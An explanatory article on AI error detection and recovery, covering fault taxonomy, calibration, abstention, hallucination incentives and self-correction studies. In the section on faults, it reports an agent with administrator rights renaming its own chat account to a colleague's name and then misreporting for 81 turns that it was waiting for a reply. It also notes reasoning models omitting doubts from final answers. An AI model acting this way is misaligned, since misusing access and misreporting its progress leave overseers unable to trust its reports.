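# How AI systems detect and recover from their own errors, and how operators' feedback improves them

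## What errors, failures and recovery are

Error recovery in artificial intelligence is the process by which an AI system, or the people around it, discover that the system has gone wrong and fix the problem. It includes dealing with a single wrong output, which depends on whether anyone notices it, how far it spreads, and whether someone can undo its effects. It also includes improving the system itself. The developer, who builds the system and can change it, may improve it after learning of the mistake. Developers usually have to learn of mistakes from operators, the people who use or supervise the system in its working setting, such as analysts, clinicians or translators.

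Much of the vocabulary for errors, failures and recovery is older than the AI systems it now describes. A committee of computer engineers began to agree on definitions in 1980, and recent studies of AI still cite the version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which was written for machines of every kind.

### Language models, agents and traces

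A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. This process does not guarantee that its answers to users' questions are true, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps to reach a goal. The tools may be a web browser, a chat program or a company's database. Ordinary software, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, connects the model to its tools. The harness assembles what the model reads, calls the tools, keeps track of progress and schedules checks. The harness can fail too. The researchers scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one agent system and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed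 a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its observations, reasoning and actions. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write it as an opening observation followed by a triple for each step (reasoning, action, new observation). In one of their traces, an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the airline's site and resumes the query. Without the trace, an observer would see only that the search took extra steps.

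### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, such as bad training data, a software bug or a misleading instruction.

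The "may" in the definition of an error matters because many errors never reach a user. The system may overwrite the wrong value, never need it, or use a correct copy instead. Faults can also lie dormant. For example, if a translation model was trained on garbled data for one dialect, the fault does no harm until someone submits a text in that dialect.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows the whole chain from error to failure. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for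 a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes without the agent having copied the repository or started the server.

Wang and colleagues identify the decision to rename an account as the fault. The resulting error had two parts. The company's user directory contained a wrong name, and the agent's working state falsely indicated that Alex had received the question. Two observations in the trace contained evidence of the error, but neither led to a correction. The failure was the missing server. The two parts of the error need separate repairs because resetting the agent's state would not restore the account's original name.

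The cause is "adjudged or hypothesized" because identifying it involves judgment. Somebody else could trace it further back, to whatever in the model's training led the agent to rename, or blame the person who gave the agent administrator rights. Where to stop is partly a practical choice, since an operator can withdraw the rights the same afternoon, while only the developer can retrain the model.

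The chain also continues from one system to the next, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. If a tool's server fails, the agent that called it faces an external fault. The server can fail in timing, by returning a result late or never, or in content, by returning a result that is wrong or unusable. A wrong number in the right format is harder to notice than a timeout.

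### Where the system ends

Suppose an office uses a language model to draft reports. One draft contains a false claim, but a reviewer removes it, and the final report is correct. Does this count as a failure?

The model failed because its service is to deliver drafts, and it delivered one containing a false claim. The office, whose service is the finished report, did not fail, because the claim remained an internal error and never reached the outside. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that a component has failed once an error becomes part of what it delivers, even if the error remains internal to the larger system. So people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether "the AI failed" because they draw the system's boundary in different places.

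*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained apparently AI-generated errors, including references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Whatever review took place did not remove these errors before the report reached the government, so they became the firm's failure as well as the model's.

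The boundary also affects whether a system is fit for use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. With an assistant, a person checks the output before it takes effect.

Under these definitions, a vendor can count the reviewer as part of the system, so that the model's false drafts are no longer failures when the reviewer catches them. The vendor must then also count the reviewer's misses, because a reviewer inside the boundary is a component and can fail like any other. Moving the boundary doesn't make the model any better, but it does make the office's dependence on its reviewer explicit.

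Conversely, a failure may be visible only when the system's boundary is drawn more widely. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The technician's action is wrong, though no component seems to have failed when examined alone.

Drawing a boundary does not settle what counts as correct. Pan and colleagues consider a system to have behaved reliably if it detects a gap in its own reasoning and abstains or passes the case to a person. A client who needed the answer by a deadline might disagree. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such disputes. In their account, a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification contained the fault.

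### Resilience and its neighbours

Resilience is the ability to keep or regain acceptable service after an error has occurred, though usage varies. Avižienis and colleagues list it as a synonym for fault tolerance, which means avoiding failures while faults are present. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) treats resilience engineering as a complement to traditional measures such as the mean time between failures. Pan and colleagues use the term recoverability, and propose measuring it by how long a system takes to detect and repair a failure and how often rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) succeeds.

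Accuracy is simpler. It is the share of outputs that are right, and it carries no information about what happens after a wrong one.

Reliability is correct service that continues over time and under stated conditions. Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure one part of reliability, consistency, by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that solves every task in three runs out of five has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency score of 0.04. A second agent that solves three fifths of the tasks every time and the others never is also 60% accurate, but its score is 1, and an operator can learn which jobs to give it. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which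 combines this score with several others, had improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. They used two sets of test tasks and one harness for each, so the size of the gap may be different for other work.

Robustness is dependability under external faults and changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. When they made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, most models lost little accuracy. Some models lost considerable accuracy when they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

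Robustness mostly concerns whether a disturbance disrupts a system, while resilience mostly concerns whether the system recovers, including from mistakes that had no external cause. An agent might make very few errors but be unable to recover from any of them. In practice the two overlap. For example, an agent that retries after a timeout scores well on robustness because it recovers.

### A fast process and a slow one

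Recovery from an error happens within a task and takes seconds or hours. A person or a system detects the error, stops it from spreading to other documents or decisions, and returns the system to a correct state. Improvement happens across versions of the system and may take months. An operator notices an error and reports it, and the developer then diagnoses the fault, changes the system, and tests the change.

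The fast process deals with errors and the slow one with faults, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. The agent in the flight search returned to its query, but the model that had picked the wrong field did not change. Such recoveries are common. Duan and colleagues counted them for 54.8% of errors in desktop-computer tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, but a recovery does not by itself improve the next run.

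Each step can also fail separately. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one, so the same loop returned in another form. These figures illustrate a pattern better than they measure its frequency, because failed recoveries are to be expected in failed runs, and a language model did the annotation without a human check on its agreement.

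The slow process corresponds to what Avižienis and colleagues call corrective maintenance, which removes faults that have produced errors and "have been reported". It needs someone from outside the system. Developers often isolate a fault first with a patch or a workaround and remove it later. They then test again, because a repair can introduce a regression, a case the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Pan and colleagues recommend the same loop for AI under its traditional name, a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. They add that changing the model, the prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier test results.

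Quick recovery can hinder the slower process of improving the system, because developers may not learn that an error occurred. An operator may correct a mistranslated word in five seconds and move on without reporting it, and many errors go unreported this way. Engineers see a similar problem in machines with spare parts. If spares replace failed parts without an alert, nobody notices that the spares are running out.

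### A worked example

In this invented example, an office uses a translation tool that produces 10,000 outputs a week. The tool automatically checks its outputs before operators see them.

| In one week | Outputs | Assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 200 | 2% of 10,000 |
| Caught by the tool's own checks | 120 | 60% of 200 |
| Noticed by operators | 40 | 50% of the remaining 80 |
| Reported to the developer | 10 | 25% of the 40 noticed |
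| Passed into use unnoticed | 40 | 20% of 200 |

Assume also that the tool or the operators correct every error they catch, and that the tool keeps no record of its own catches for the developer. That week, the language model inside the tool had 200 failures, the tool (the model together with its checks) had 80, and the office, which includes the operators, had 40. A failure rate quoted for this office could be off by a factor of five if the boundary isn't stated.

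The developer hears of 10 of the 200 errors. Ten reports in 10,000 outputs suggest an error rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 2%. In a real office nobody would know the total was 200, because 40 of the errors went unnoticed.

The value of the ten reports depends on how well they represent the rest of the errors. If they lead the developer to fix a fault that causes a quarter of the errors of every kind, wrong translations fall to 150 a week. If the same share is caught as before, 30 pass into use instead of 40. But if the reports lead only to faults that produce the conspicuous errors operators were already noticing, and the developer removes all 40 of those errors, wrong translations fall to 160. The tool's checks still catch 120, and the other 40 still pass into use. The tool then looks perfect to the developer because the reports have stopped.

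## Knowing when an answer may be wrong

In the worked example, the translation tool's own checks catch 120 of its 200 weekly errors. The tool has no answer key, so the checks rely on other signs that an output is doubtful. Most of these signs are confidence scores, which estimate the probability that an output is correct.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. Measuring calibration takes a large set of answers, each known to be right or wrong, because it can't be checked on a single answer.

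ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use three measures. Let *p* be the confidence in an answer, written as a fraction, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

- The calibration gap is the average of *p* − *y*, which is positive when a system is overconfident. Opposite mistakes cancel, so a system that is too confident about half its answers and equally underconfident about the rest has a gap of zero.
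- Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this cancelling. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. The result depends on the choice of bins.
- The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, and a system gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and says 25% each time can expect 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

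*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, which is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. If a system instead reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, it is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly. A developer can fix this second system by recalibration, which uses answers of known correctness to map each raw score to the accuracy observed at that score. Recalibration can't help the first system because it gives every answer the same score.

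The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the scores do no better than chance and 1 when they separate the answers perfectly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a confidence with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 of blind guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was among the newest. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two leaders are tied to three decimal places, so Flash-Lite is the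 better evidence that calibration doesn't simply improve with each release.

### Abstention and coverage

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

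Suppose the translation tool is well calibrated and its 10,000 weekly outputs fall into three groups: 8,000 at 99.5% confidence (40 wrong), 1,500 at 96% (60 wrong) and 500 at 80% (100 wrong).

| Rule | Coverage | Errors delivered | Error rate among delivered | Correct outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Withhold the 80% group | 95% | 100 | 1.1% | 400 |
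| Withhold the 80% and 96% groups | 80% | 40 | 0.5% | 1,840 |

The first 500 withheld outputs include 100 errors, and the next 1,500 include only 60. If the tool checked only confidence, it would have to withhold about 1,000 outputs to catch the assumed 120 errors, and 880 of those outputs would be correct. Somebody has to review those 880, so the right threshold depends on how the cost of a reviewer's time compares with the cost of an undetected error.

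Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model declines to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing abstention rates beside accuracy, because a model that is 85% accurate and declines 5% of questions behaves quite differently from one that is equally accurate but declines 40%.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The method that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already produces. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Combining the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a score such as perplexity, which is low when those probabilities are high. Many commercial models do not give users access to these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording as well as content. For example, a model that puts nearly all its probability on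 a Thursday delivery may still divide it between "on Thursday", "this Thursday" and "Thursday's delivery". *Semantic Energy* (2025) adds that the probability compares an answer only with the model's other possible answers, and does not directly measure how likely the answer is to be true.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, as in ConfidenceBench. This method works with any model, but the percentage may partly reflect how the request is phrased. In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token for "yes".

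A third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the correct date is in autumn, but even someone who didn't know the date could tell from the disagreement that at least two were.

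Counting matching answers is harder when they are whole sentences. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting false answers in 2024, groups answers by meaning first. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. The evaluator samples *K* answers, and a second model judges for each pair whether each answer implies the other. If so, both go into the same group. With *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

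H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

and dividing by log *K* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If six of ten translations have the delivery on Thursday, three on Friday and one next week, H is about 0.90 and the scaled score is 0.39. Ten different wordings of "Thursday" score 0. Ten different days would score 1.

None of these signals is consistently strong. In a comparison on six sets of questions, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.70 for perplexity, 0.50 to 0.61 for P(True), and 0.44 to 0.74 for a semantic measure, which did worse than chance (0.50) on one set. The paper's own method reached 0.68 to 0.83, but this result needs independent confirmation.

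Entropy scores also become harder to interpret as models improve. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions says "I don't know" consistently, so its refusals have the same low entropy as its confident correct answers. For citation requests, the signal was inverted, with lower entropy indicating a less reliable answer.

### Confidence in agents

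An agent's confidence at a given step could refer to that step or to the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it for the whole task, so the confidence stated after each step should match the probability that the task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It is often unclear whether a single step was "correct", because many different steps can lead to success.

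By this standard, agents are very overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77% and a success rate of 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE had dropped from 0.46 to 0.34, still a large error. An operator who steps in only after an agent expresses doubt would usually be too late.

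Asking agents for their confidence at a different time or in a different way helps a little. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. They also found that telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers the explanation that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. The paper recommends using agents' stated confidence to rank cases, and recalibrating it before treating it as a probability.

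Developers with access to a model's internal representations (the numbers its network computes while working) can use them to better predict whether it succeeded. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares this approach with using token probabilities or the pattern of confidence over a whole trace. Token probabilities were the weakest predictor, and a method using internal representations was best in all nine combinations of model and environment. An office that rents a model over the internet normally can't use this method.

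### Unfamiliar inputs

Another way to anticipate errors is to examine the input instead of the answer. A typical detector converts each input into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures how far that list is from the lists for inputs the system has handled reliably, and flags the input if the distance is too large. In the translation office, this could flag the first contract submitted to a tool that had previously handled only letters.

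An input's distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. An unfamiliar contract may be easy to translate, while a small change to a familiar input can cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and lead some models to answer incorrectly. A detector might miss it because it closely resembles the well-known riddle about a pound and a kilogram, or about feathers and bricks.

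Confidence scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, because a recalibration holds only for the kind of data that produced it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated P(True) for small open models on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, which included questions about obscure subjects. With a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. Scores recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA were too cautious, which did less damage. An office that starts receiving a new kind of document therefore needs labelled examples of that kind before relying on the old threshold.

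### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucinations are a statistical consequence of a model's initial training on text. An arbitrary fact such as a birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no mistakes.

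Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach models to say "I don't know" because of the way developers test them. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined graded this way. On such tests, a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed.

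They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%.

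The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model that maximised its benchmark score would do. How much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive has to be measured. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that this incentive causes overconfidence and lists other causes, including training on human ratings that reward a confident manner. Moon measured a similar effect in four families of open models. When developers trained them on preferences between answers, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. New benchmark rules would not directly change that stage of training.

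There is better evidence that right-or-wrong rewards during training do harm. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often make calibration worse, and adds a Brier score to the reward. The reward becomes *y* − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the model's stated confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%, and −0.8 if it claims certainty. The model can therefore still guess, but it has a reason to state low confidence when it does. Training with this method improved both accuracy and calibration.

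Another objection is that a single penalty can't represent the different harms of different mistakes. Kalai and colleagues concede this but reply that separate penalties for each use would be impractical for a shared benchmark. An office setting its own threshold doesn't have that problem, because it knows how harmful its mistakes are.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Writing the penalty into the question works only if the model acts on it. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, at three stages of training, with 500 short factual questions for the main comparison. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the models ignored the threshold, and raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

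Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all of them scored below a model that never answered. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, telling them to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold of either 25% or 80%. One 30-billion-parameter model answered 100% of a set of synthetic text questions at the 25% threshold and 99.8% at the 80% threshold.

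These results don't refute the argument about incentives, because nobody had trained the models under the proposed scoring. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on the model to interpret an instruction about when to answer. Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, releasing an answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. The table gives averages for the 12 models.

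| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Accuracy | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold behaves as a threshold should, but its advantage in points was clear only at 50%. The recalibration also used answers from the same set of questions, a favourable condition that was absent in the move from TriviaQA to PopQA.

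Moon's attempts to train the behaviour into one model were less successful. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which was not used in training. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%. A second model did better, so the failure may not be general.

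### Questions that have no answer

The questions in all these tests had correct answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model should decline to answer no matter how much it knows. In one example, a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the information before the final question in a solvable problem. They tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response abstained. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

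Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem was unsolvable without saying so.

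AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and its result on reasoning rests on two pairs of them. Later evidence on reasoning is more favourable, though it concerns a different skill. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings. More reasoning may help a model judge its answer to a well-posed question but still lead it to fill gaps in a badly posed one. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no training. An instruction describing when to abstain raised abstention without causing many needless refusals.

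### Confidently and consistently wrong

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining in this way can prevent errors only when the model is uncertain about its answer.

Suppose the translation model learned from garbled data that a dialect's word for "postponed" means "cancelled". If it is asked ten times, it writes "cancelled" every time, so the semantic entropy is zero. Its token probabilities are high, and it will probably state high confidence if asked. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag anything, because the dialect was in the training data. These signals can correctly indicate that the model is certain and still miss the error.

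*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents hallucinations that Mistral, Gemma and Llama models produced with high certainty, including when measured by semantic entropy, even though the models had the knowledge to answer correctly. These hallucinations were more common when the researchers made sampling less random. An operator who reduces randomness to make a tool more consistent may therefore also remove the disagreement between sampled answers that would have exposed a mistake.

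Good calibration doesn't prevent a tool from being consistently wrong about one kind of text, because calibration is an average. The tool's most confident group contained 8,000 outputs and 40 errors, which matches its stated confidence of 99.5%. If 30 of those errors were on the only 30 texts in the dialect that week, the tool would have been wrong about all of them while still being well calibrated overall. Neither rule in the earlier table would withhold any of those 30 outputs.

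A developer could find the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each dialect, but would need correct translations to compare against and a reason to single out the dialect. Without these, the warning has to come from outside the model, from a dictionary, a reader of the dialect, or a second model that did not learn the same mistake.

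## How well AI systems correct their own mistakes

If a translation tool writes "cancelled" for a dialect word that means "postponed", it could check its translation before anyone reads it. Whether this helps depends on how well the tool can recognise the error, correct it, and report it to an operator if the correction fails.

Recognising an error and recovering from it are separate abilities. In ReInBench, a dataset of agent errors built by Duan and colleagues, agents recovered from 725 errors, but in 172 of these cases the trace contains no sign that the agent recognised the error. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has enough information to choose, then picks the right product without ever remarking on the loop. By contrast, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents flagged a deviation but kept the false belief behind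 it.

How well a model corrects its mistakes also depends on the information it has. A model that re-reads its answer has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. Researchers call correction under these conditions intrinsic self-correction. A failed software test, an error message or a search result gives the model new evidence. A model that repairs an error after seeing a failed test might not have found the error without it.

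### The argument for re-reading

The case for having a model re-read its work has three premises:

- Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
- The model can do this checking on its own work.
- It acts on what it finds, changing wrong answers and leaving right ones alone.

If all three hold, the developer gets fewer errors for the price of some extra computation.

In 2023, papers on methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, reported improvements. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts the objections that followed. Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued that the literature often overstated self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair evaluations. Some of the reported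 gains had depended on an answer key. If a model revises only when the key shows that its answer is wrong, it can't change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Another response was to train models directly to correct their own answers. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others).

### Tasks that are easy to check

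Checking an answer is easier than finding one in some tasks but not in others. Stav and colleagues compared both kinds of task, using five models or model families. In satisfiability (SAT) problems, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Re-reading removed an average of 66% of the models' errors on these problems. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

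Re-reading improved accuracy much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had not changed any SAT answers from right to wrong, but on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it did so slightly more often than it corrected a wrong answer.

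The researchers also had two language models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each kind of task in BBEH. These ratings correlated with the average gain from re-reading (0.65). Results pooled across the models improved on every benchmark, which is more favourable than the 2023 findings.

Some parts of a translation are easier to check than others. A tool can easily check that every number in a letter also appears in the translation, but checking whether a dialect word means "postponed" takes the same knowledge as translating it.

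### Errors in a model's own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the second premise by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and states that the answer is 3. In the other, that false statement stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself can't lack the necessary knowledge. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

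1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 40% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on problems that ranged from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%.

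Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training.

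These results come from planted errors, so they may make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so attributing an error to someone else was usually not enough. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, as with the garbled dialect.

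Reasoning models already do some of this checking before they give a final answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this is one reason the strongest models in their study, from the Gemini Pro line, gained less from checking again. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction is correlated with lower accuracy. This could be partly because harder questions take longer.

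### Repaired and spoiled answers

The third premise requires a model to change its wrong answers and keep its right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both in 29 open models. The tasks were yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and questions about inferring causes from correlations (Corr2Cause). Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

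(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

This is positive only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), so that fraction is the break-even accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 | 65% |
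| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

The smallest model's accuracy improved the most, even though revision made nearly a fifth of its correct answers wrong, because it had few correct answers to begin with. Llama-3.1-70B was just as good at correcting errors, but it started with so many correct answers that revision introduced more errors than it fixed. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

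The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang tried five wordings on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. Wordings that pressed the model harder to change its answer turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an extreme case in Stav and colleagues' study, which used the word game Codenames. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

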